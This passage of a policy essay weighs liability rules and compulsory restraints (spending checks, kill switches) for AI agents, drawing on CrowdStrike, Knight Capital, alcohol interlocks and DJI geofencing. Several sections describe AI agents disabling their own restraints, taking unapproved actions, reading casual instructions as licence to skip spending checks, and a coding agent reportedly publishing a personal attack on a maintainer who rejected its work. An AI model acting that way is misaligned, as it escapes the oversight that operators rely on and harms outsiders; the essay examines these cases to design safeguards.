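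The cybersecurity company CrowdStrike sells software that blocks attacks on its customers' computers. In July 2024 it sent out a faulty update that crashed millions of Windows machines, which was in effect an enormous false stop. Delta Air Lines cancelled about 7,000 flights, put its losses at more than $500 million and sued CrowdStrike in Georgia that October.

CrowdStrike's lawyers said that the contract capped its liability in the single-digit millions of dollars, and blamed Delta for its own slow recovery. A cap below $10 million would cover less than 2% of the claimed loss. In May 2025 a judge allowed Delta to pursue claims of gross negligence and computer trespass. Courts often refuse to enforce a cap against a claim of gross negligence. The judge decided only that the claims could go ahead, not that CrowdStrike was grossly negligent, but the ruling shows that a customer with enough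 money can challenge a cap. The purchasing company, with EUR 30,000 at stake, would probably spend more than that on lawyers.

American securities law puts more of the responsibility on the operator. The Securities and Exchange Commission's market access rule requires brokers to have controls that block erroneous orders and orders above preset limits. With limited exceptions, the broker must have direct and exclusive control over them. A broker can buy the software from a vendor but remains responsible for whether it works.

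In August 2012 the trading firm Knight Capital installed new software incorrectly, and its system sent millions of unintended orders to the market in about 45 minutes. Knight lost more than $460 million. The regulator later fined it $12 million, finding among other things that it had no adequate control to compare outgoing orders with incoming ones. Knight bore most of the loss, but the risk of such a loss had not led it to install the control. This suggests that companies can underestimate a rare failure even when they would pay for it, though one case can't show how well the rule works in general.

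Exclusive control suits a trading firm with its own engineers. A purchasing company could also have exclusive control over its supplier list and spending limits, but it would gain little from formal control over code it can't understand.

States commonly require ignition interlock manufacturers to carry product liability insurance and to indemnify the state, meaning they cover claims brought against it over the device. The insurance makes it more likely that someone injured by a faulty interlock will get paid, while the indemnity protects only the state. Drivers who lost wages in an outage such as Intoxalock's might get nothing from a policy written for injuries and damaged property, so a law requiring insurance for AI restraints would have to specify whether the insurance covers false stops.

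### Ways to divide the loss

Yao proposes looking at who controlled the part of the process that went wrong and what the user had authorised. For a restraint, the operator would be responsible for its list and settings, and the vendor for the code. This puts the cost on the company best placed to prevent the failure, but responsibility can be hard to divide. When the restraint blocked the renamed supplier, the operator's list was out of date, but the vendor had also chosen to match suppliers by name rather than by company registration number, which would have been more reliable.

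Dividing the loss according to who had control depends on records, and Yao treats the log of interactions between the person and the agent as the main evidence. If the log is missing, the law could shift the burden of proof to the party that was required to keep it. Always presuming that the vendor was at fault would be a mistake, because an operator that held the only log could then delete it and win. An accidental crash might also destroy the log, so the party that kept it should be able to use other evidence, such as the hash codes filed with the outside body and the cloud host's records.

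Compulsory insurance deals with insolvency. If an insurer covers the full EUR 1,000,000 and charges for the actual risk, better testing cuts the vendor's premium by about EUR 10,000, even if the vendor has almost no assets. But the insurer has to be able to tell which vendors test properly. If it charges everyone the same, careful testing doesn't lower a vendor's premium. Insurers also have few past claims to base prices on, and one bad update could produce thousands of claims on the same day.

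The German parliament has asked its government to examine compulsory insurance for the EU representatives of foreign manufacturers, and possibly a privately funded compensation fund. The request isn't binding, according to A&O Shearman. A fund could pay the visitor when nobody else can, but if every vendor contributed the same amount, careful vendors would subsidise careless ones.

The law could also take a benefit away from companies that break the rules. In *Delegation Rights*, Zhang and Xu (2026) model a user, an agent's provider and an online platform. Because some of the harm falls on others, the provider spends too little on safety if users have an unconditional right to let agents operate their accounts. Zhang and Xu propose certifying agents that meet a verifiable standard. The platform can't refuse a certified agent merely because it is automated, but it can shut out an agent that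 doesn't comply. This threat works even on a provider with no assets to seize. The approach reduced overall losses in their simulations, but these used illustrative numbers and don't show how large the effect would be in practice.

A law could cap the liability of an operator that kept its restraint running and remove the cap if the operator tampered with it. The operator would then have a strong reason to leave the restraint alone, but also a stronger reason to hide any tampering, so the law might let an operator that reports promptly keep some of the cap's protection. The cap should be removed only if the tampering is connected to the harm. A company whose manager raised the spending limit in May shouldn't lose the cap for an unrelated vendor defect in October.

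Dividing the loss according to what each company controls seems the best of these rules to start from, because it gives each company a reason to look after its own part. It works only if the records survive and someone can pay, so it also needs insurance and a rule that shifts the burden of proof when records are missing. None of the sources tests this combination on real AI agents, and the best rule would change if precautions cost more or prevented less harm than in the worked example.

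### When the agent disables its own restraint

Neither the rules for malfunctions nor those for tampering clearly cover an agent that switches off its own restraint. Many contracts might exclude damage caused by "tampering", and a vendor could then refuse to pay even if its own agent did the tampering. The law should therefore allow such exclusions only for tampering by people.

A vendor that supplied both the agent and the restraint should normally pay, since it sold an agent with a restraint that couldn't hold it. The recitals to the EU directive support this, because under them a manufacturer that designs a product able to develop unexpected behaviour remains liable for harm that behaviour causes.

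If the agent and the restraint came from different vendors, each might blame the other, and both might blame the operator. Yao would use the log to find where the agent departed from what the user had authorised. He calls it "autonomous drift" when an agent changes its goals or takes unapproved actions without checking with the user. He compares this to an employee who leaves his work to do something of his own, for which the employer may not be liable. He also draws on strict product liability. On this view, if an agent removed the approval step without permission, responsibility would usually shift from the operator towards the vendors.

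The operator may still have made the tampering possible. Yao describes a coding agent that reportedly published a personal attack on a software maintainer in February 2026, after he rejected its contribution. The operator had let it publish blog posts and didn't review the post first. A purchasing company that gave its agent an administrator's login would be in a similar position, especially if the vendor had warned against it. An operator could easily withhold that login, so it should pay at least part of the loss. But a company that rents a finished agent may not be able to choose the agent's permissions, in which case the vendor that chose them should pay.

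An agent may also misread an ordinary instruction as permission, as OpenAI said its coding agents had done. If a purchasing manager writes "get this part today, whatever it takes", a court would have to decide whether that authorised the agent to skip the spending check. It shouldn't count as authorisation, because people often write such things without meaning them literally, and a restraint is supposed to hold however the agent interprets its instructions.

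The visitor shouldn't have to wait for the companies to settle their argument. When several manufacturers are liable for the same damage, the EU directive lets the injured person claim the full amount from any of them, and the one that pays can then pursue the others. A vendor might still argue that nobody could have discovered this particular weakness in its restraint, though after the incidents of 2026 it could hardly claim that nobody knew agents might try such tricks.

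## Whether to make the restraint compulsory

A company that had to pay in full for everything its purchasing agent did wrong might keep a restraint running without any law telling it to. The case for compulsion needs all four of these premises to be true:

- AI agents can harm people outside the company that runs them.
- The company doesn't bear the whole cost of that harm.
- Restraints reduce the harm.
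- Without a law, too few companies use restraints, or they drop them too easily.

### Testing the premises

The incidents of 2026, such as the Hugging Face break-in, leave little doubt that agents can harm outsiders, but they are weak evidence of how often agents do so in ordinary use. More people are certainly exposed to such harm. Matias and Zhang note that many of the agent tools available by early 2026 were for finance and business operations, and that Muse, an agent system Meta released in September, quickly reached more than four million users.

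The second premise is true of only some harm. If the agent spends EUR 8,000 on the wrong paper, the company loses the money and has a good reason to prevent a repeat. If the agent buys a heater that burns a visitor, the company may pay nothing, because the visitor may be unable to prove that the company was careless. The premise therefore supports a duty for agents that can affect outsiders, but not for agents that only sort the company's own files. It would weaken if compulsory insurance and better evidence made operators pay for more of the harm they cause.

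The evidence that restraints reduce harm is encouraging but indirect, because it comes mostly from recorded agent runs and from car ignition interlocks, whose software a driver can't rewrite. It is still reasonable to expect a restraint to enforce an exact rule such as a spending limit. Nobody has yet run an experiment in which a vendor gives restraints to a random half of its customers and compares the two groups' losses.

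The best survey of voluntary use covers products rather than the companies that run them. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, 2026) examined 30 widely used agents as they stood at the end of 2025. Developers documented a way to pause or stop 20 of them. Four agents that can run autonomously had no documented stop control: Alibaba's MobileAgent, HubSpot Breeze, IBM watsonx and n8n. On some business platforms, a customer's only options are to stop every agent at once or withdraw the whole deployment.

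A stop control only shuts an agent down, so the survey's findings on guardrails are more relevant. Nine of the 30 agents had no documented guardrails. Four browser agents asked for approval before risky steps such as payments, which is close to the purchasing company's EUR 5,000 rule. Seven of the 13 business platforms described guardrails that customers could set up, but no sandbox. On a platform like that, the purchasing company has a restraint only if someone at the company has configured one.

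Staufer and colleagues based these figures on public documents and didn't test the products, so they may have missed undocumented controls or counted ones that don't work. Only four of the 30 developers sent substantive comments, and the products may have changed since. The survey also can't show how many operators switch the controls on, which is the subject of the fourth premise.

Companies can abandon a voluntary promise. *The Law of Stop* (2026), which compares rules for halting AI systems, lists no binding halting provision in Google DeepMind's safety framework or in the commitments that AI companies made in Seoul in 2024.

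### A break-even test

Even if all four premises are true, compulsion may cost more than it saves. It is worthwhile if:

H × p × c > R + F + S

H is the harm that agents would do to outsiders each year without restraints, p is the share of that harm a restraint prevents, and c is the share of operators who comply. R is the cost of running the restraints, F is the cost of false stops, and S is the expected cost of the new security risk, such as an attack on a vendor that many operators share.

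The following numbers are invented. A country has 100,000 agents, which each cause an average of EUR 400 of harm a year, so H is EUR 40 million. A restraint prevents 60% of an agent's harm, and 70% of operators comply. The duty then prevents 40 × 0.6 × 0.7 = EUR 16.8 million of harm a year.

Running a restraint costs EUR 80 a year, or EUR 5.6 million for the 70,000 restrained agents. Two false stops per agent each year, at EUR 40 per stop, add another EUR 5.6 million. An attack through a shared vendor would cost EUR 400 million and has a 0.5% chance of happening each year, which adds an expected EUR 2 million. The total is EUR 13.2 million a year, so the duty passes by EUR 3.6 million, though the table shows how easily that could change.

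| Change to the example | Harm prevented (EUR million) | Costs (EUR million) | Net gain (EUR million) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 16.8 | 13.2 | 3.6 |
| Four false stops a year instead of two | 16.8 | 18.8 | −2.0 |
| Restraints prevent 45% of harm | 12.6 | 13.2 | −0.6 |
| Only half of operators comply | 12.0 | 10.0 | 2.0 |
| The 30% who don't comply cause 60% of the harm | 9.6 | 13.2 | −3.6 |
| 30% of operators would have used a restraint anyway | 9.6 | 8.4 | 1.2 |

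Low compliance reduces the benefit of the duty, but it also reduces the total cost, because operators who ignore the duty don't pay for restraints. Which operators ignore it matters much more than how many do. The formula assumes that non-compliant operators are no more dangerous than the rest, but careless operators are probably the least likely to comply.

In the last row, the duty gets credit only for operators who would not otherwise have used a restraint. The example also leaves out the outside body's budget, which at EUR 2 million a year would turn the EUR 1.2 million gain into a loss.

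### Alcohol detection in every new car

In 2021 the US Congress told the road safety regulator, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), to require all new cars to have technology that detects impaired drivers and prevents or limits their driving. The technology must work passively, so the driver doesn't have to blow into a device. Like the duty on AI agents, this requirement would apply to people who have done nothing wrong. The rule was due in November 2024, with a possible extension of up to three years. NHTSA had not proposed a rule by 24 October 2026, according to The Blaze's *KILL-SWITCH UPDATE* (2026).

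NHTSA's *Advanced Impaired Driving Prevention Technology* (2026), a report to Congress, explains the delay. No car in production can passively measure whether a driver is over the legal limit, and the technology still makes too many errors near that limit. Americans make about 227 billion car trips a year, and NHTSA says even 99.9% accuracy could produce "millions to tens of millions" of errors annually. That estimate is lower than a direct calculation gives, since 0.1% of 227 billion is 227 million.

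Most of those errors would affect sober drivers. NHTSA cites an estimate of 127 million episodes of drunk driving in 2020. If the technology were right 99.9% of the time for drunk and sober drivers alike, it would stop about 127 million drunk trips and 227 million sober ones, so nearly two stops in three would be mistakes. In The Independent's *Federal law would stop the cars of drunk or impaired drivers*, a carmakers' association similarly objects that a false positive on one trip in 10,000 could affect thousands of sober drivers a day. Across all American trips, that rate would produce about 62,000 false positives a day.

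The requirement might still pass the break-even test. NHTSA puts the cost to society of deaths in alcohol-impaired crashes at about $165 billion in 2023. If a 99.9% accurate system prevented half of that cost, its false stops would cancel the benefit only if they cost more than about $360 each, leaving aside the price of the equipment. At 99% accuracy, the threshold would fall to about $36, which is less than many people would lose by missing a day's work. NHTSA knows of no technology claimed to come anywhere near 99.9%.

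Early in 2026 the House voted 268–164 against removing funding for the requirement to put impaired driver detection technology in new vehicles. But in June a House committee approved an amendment to delay the requirement, order more studies and strengthen privacy protections, according to La Nación's *Oficial y confirmado*. Researchers at Virginia Tech doubt the timetable. One of them, Naomi Dunn, calls the 2027 target "optimistic at best" in WSLS's *Federal law could require impaired driver detection technology in new vehicles* (2026).

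Automatic emergency braking has had similar problems. In November 2026 NHTSA proposed moving the deadline for new cars from 2029 to 2031 because the technology had progressed less than expected. In *Feds Want to Delay Critical Automatic Emergency Braking Tech in New Cars*, Perez (2026) also quotes a safety group that calls the delay unnecessary and dangerous.

A spending limit for an AI agent is much closer to being ready. NHTSA has to write an objective test, so that a manufacturer can know in advance whether a car will pass. A rule such as "hold every order above EUR 5,000" could meet that standard. But agents can act far more often than people drive. If an agent takes two actions a second and the restraint wrongly stops 0.1% of them, it makes about 173 false stops a day.

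### DJI's no-fly zones

In 2013, the drone maker DJI voluntarily introduced a restraint, geofencing software that used satellite positioning to keep its drones out of restricted areas, such as those around airports and prisons. DJI (2025) announced that from 13 January the software would warn American customers in these areas instead of blocking their drones. The change covered most of its consumer and business drones. Engadget's *DJI will no longer block US users from flying drones* lists nuclear power plants and wildfires among the places where the software would no longer stop drones.

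Some of DJI's reasons for removing the block concern false stops. Pilots who already had instant approval from the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) still had to apply to DJI and wait for a manual review, which delayed businesses and rescue services. DJI's map also didn't always match the FAA's. A better map and faster unlocking might have solved both problems without removing the block. DJI adds that operators are responsible for their own flights, and that regulators had more than ten years to require geofencing but chose other measures, such as Remote ID, which makes a drone broadcast the equivalent of a number plate.

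It is hard to tell whether the change has done harm. DJI says there was no evidence of increased risk after it made a similar change in Europe in 2024. Commercial UAV News' *Understanding and Contextualizing the DJI Drones GEO System Updates* predicted more incidents and doubted that Remote ID would detect enough drones. *FAA Data Shows Drone Sightings Near Airports Nearly Doubled in Second Quarter* (Magill, 2026) reports 601 sightings in April–June 2026, up from 320 in the previous quarter. That rise looks seasonal, because there were 617 in the same months of 2025. All these figures come from after the change, so they can't show its effect.

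Wildfire figures don't settle the question either. DVIDS's *Busy airspace* (2026) counts 218 drone sightings over wildfires in 2025, more than a national total of 125 over seven years. But 184 of the 218 were at the Los Angeles fires in January, and a drone hit a firefighting aircraft there four days before DJI's change.

Without a block, the authorities depend more on punishing drone pilots afterwards. FAA (2026) reports fines for 18 operations between 2023 and 2025. Magill's figures show 1,453 drone sightings near airports in the last nine months of 2025. A sighting doesn't prove a violation, but the gap suggests that few offenders pay a fine.

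DJI's decision is good evidence for the part of the fourth premise about dropping restraints too easily. The company removed a restraint from most of its American drones with a software update, and no law prevented it.

### Support for a narrower duty

Backers of the AI Kill Switch Act make some of the same arguments for compulsion. In a press release from Rep. Ted Lieu's office, *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch for AI* (2026), Brendan Steinhauser of the Alliance for Secure AI says no law guarantees that the companies building the most powerful models can shut them down. Hamza Chaudhry of the Future of Life Institute points to controlled tests in which models tried to disable their own oversight. Americans for Responsible Innovation and ControlAI also support the bill.

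Mark Beall of the AI Policy Network compares the bill to a car's brakes. He expects developers who can monitor and stop their agents to release products faster and win customers from those who can't. If he is right, developers already have a commercial reason to build these controls, which weakens the case for making them compulsory.

Lieu's office also cites an AI Policy Institute poll in which 86% of voters supported requiring a guaranteed ability to shut AI systems down. The bill's sponsors and endorsers were also backing an ability to stop a system. Someone could easily support that for the most powerful models and still oppose a compulsory check on every order a shop's agent places.

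### Objections and replies

Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, warns in Reason's *'AI Kill Switch Act' Won't Stop Rogue AI* that a mandate like the Act can create a standard that "everyone just tries to meet", so that companies stop competing on safety. Any compulsory restraint could have this effect, and it would do most harm where companies already exceed the minimum. Staufer and colleagues' survey suggests that many products have little safety to lose. A regulator can also reward companies for doing more. NHTSA says that by 2030 the insurance industry's road safety institute will count features that address risky behaviours, such as impaired driving, towards its top award.

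Thierer also says that American rules don't govern Chinese systems and could put American developers at a disadvantage. A duty on operators would partly avoid this, because it would cover an American company's purchasing agent wherever its developer was based. The company would still have to compete with foreign companies whose agents had no restraint.

TJ Marlin, chief executive of Guardrail Technologies, supports a kill-switch law in principle, but warns in Computer Weekly's *US government to consider AI Kill Switch law* that a shutdown button at every major AI company would attract anyone who wanted to steal it, fake an order or demand a ransom. He also asks what happens when a false alarm takes down something critical. His company sells AI controls, so he may gain from stricter requirements, but the Intoxalock outage shows that the danger is real.

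An always-on restraint can check orders on the company's own machines, so it doesn't need a remote shutdown button. It does need updates, and an attacker who could forge one might disable or freeze every customer's agents. Vendors could limit the damage by sending each update to a few customers first. A regulator should also approve more than one vendor.

The burden on small operators is a reasonable concern, and lawmakers have already made allowances for it. Saxena says the FRONTIER Act would place the lightest requirements on companies that only use other firms' AI tools. Anadolu Agency's *What is the US AI Kill Switch Act* reports that the Kill Switch Act would exempt personal, academic and non-commercial uses. But a small shop's agent can send a fraudulent payment as easily as a large company's. Requiring vendors to supply agents with a restraint already switched on would protect outsiders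 without making small operators configure one.

Critics of the car requirement also fear government access to private activity. Florida's governor, Ron DeSantis, says it would let the government control people's cars. Supporters of the requirement reply that the technology works inside the car and sends nothing to the authorities. MADD's *HALT Fact Sheet* (2026) rejects any system that gives the government or police access to the data.

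Supporters of the duty on AI agents can't give the same reply, because the duty requires reports to an outside body. They can say that a tampering notice needn't include the company's orders. That is less reassuring when the agent reads someone's personal email, because even the fact that they switched off a restraint at home is private. For personal agents, the law could require the restraint but have tampering alerts go only to the user.

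#### Openly released models

Anyone who runs an open-weight model can train it to stop refusing requests and can remove any restraint supplied with it. Marlin says that bad actors can run open or foreign copies beyond the reach of an American order, so a kill-switch law "controls providers, not crime".

He is right about people who intend harm, but many operators just want their work done. The purchasing company could run an open-weight model behind the same gateway as any other, because the gateway checks the order whichever model wrote it. A duty on operators therefore suits open-weight models better than a duty on developers.

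When people refuse to comply, outsiders have to rely on other protection, such as a bank that blocks suspicious payments. Governments could restrict open models, but this would also take them away from people who defend computer systems. Clem Delangue, chief executive of Hugging Face, argued after the July attack that safety depends on giving every defender broad access to AI. His company hosts open models and so has a commercial interest in them. The duty is less worthwhile if operators who use open models to avoid it cause much of the harm, as in the fifth row of the break-even table.

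### Alternatives to a universal duty

| Option | Who has to run a restraint | Facts that would favour it |
|---|---|---|
| Universal duty | Every operator, for every agent | Even simple agents often harm outsiders; restraints are cheap and cause few false stops |
| Duty by type of action | Operators whose agents can, for example, send payments, delete records or control equipment | A few kinds of action cause most of the harm, and the law can define them clearly |
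| Duty after an incident | Operators that have caused harm or disabled a restraint | A few operators cause most of the harm, and their first incidents are usually small |
| Purchasing condition | Suppliers to governments or other large buyers that insist on it | These buyers are a large part of the market, and vendors sell everyone the same product |
| Liability safe harbour | Nobody, but operators with a restraint get protection from some claims | Operators fear lawsuits, and courts can verify that the restraint was running |
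| Voluntary standard | Nobody | Customers and insurers can tell which agents meet the standard, and prefer them |

Requiring the restraint only after an incident would be the option closest to the ignition interlock, which NHTSA considers proven for convicted drivers. It would spare careful operators, but an agent's first incident might be as serious as the Hugging Face attack. The same flaw may also exist at a thousand other companies that bought the same product and have not had an incident yet.

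A government could make the restraint a condition of its own purchases sooner than it could require it by law, because it can change its contracts without new legislation. The condition would do little about companies that never sell to the government, unless vendors found it cheaper to include the restraint in every copy.

A safe harbour requires little from the state, but operators gain almost nothing from it unless they expect to lose lawsuits, which is unlikely where victims can rarely prove their case. The protection may also leave some victims who could prove their case without compensation.

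A voluntary standard is the easiest to adjust as the technology changes and, as DJI showed, the easiest to abandon.

A duty that applies only to certain types of action may do better than a universal one. Suppose that 10,000 of the invented country's agents can make payments and do an average of EUR 3,400 of harm each, while the other 90,000 do about EUR 67 each, so that the total is still EUR 40 million. A duty limited to the payment agents would prevent EUR 14.3 million of harm and cost EUR 3.1 million, even if the security risk stayed the same. The net gain of EUR 11.2 million is about three times that of the universal duty. Restraining the other agents as well would cost another EUR 10.1 million and prevent only EUR 2.5 million more harm.

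The distribution of harm is unknown but probably uneven, since an agent that can only read catalogues has few ways to hurt anyone. On present evidence, a duty based on the type of action looks like the best form of compulsion, and it fits Matias and Zhang's criteria for judging an agent's risk.

The law would have to define the types of agent it covers by what an agent's access allows it to do, not by how the vendor describes it. An agent sold for searching catalogues can still make payments if someone gives it the company's card. An operator could then avoid the duty to use a restraint by taking the card away, which would prevent a bad payment at least as well as the restraint would.
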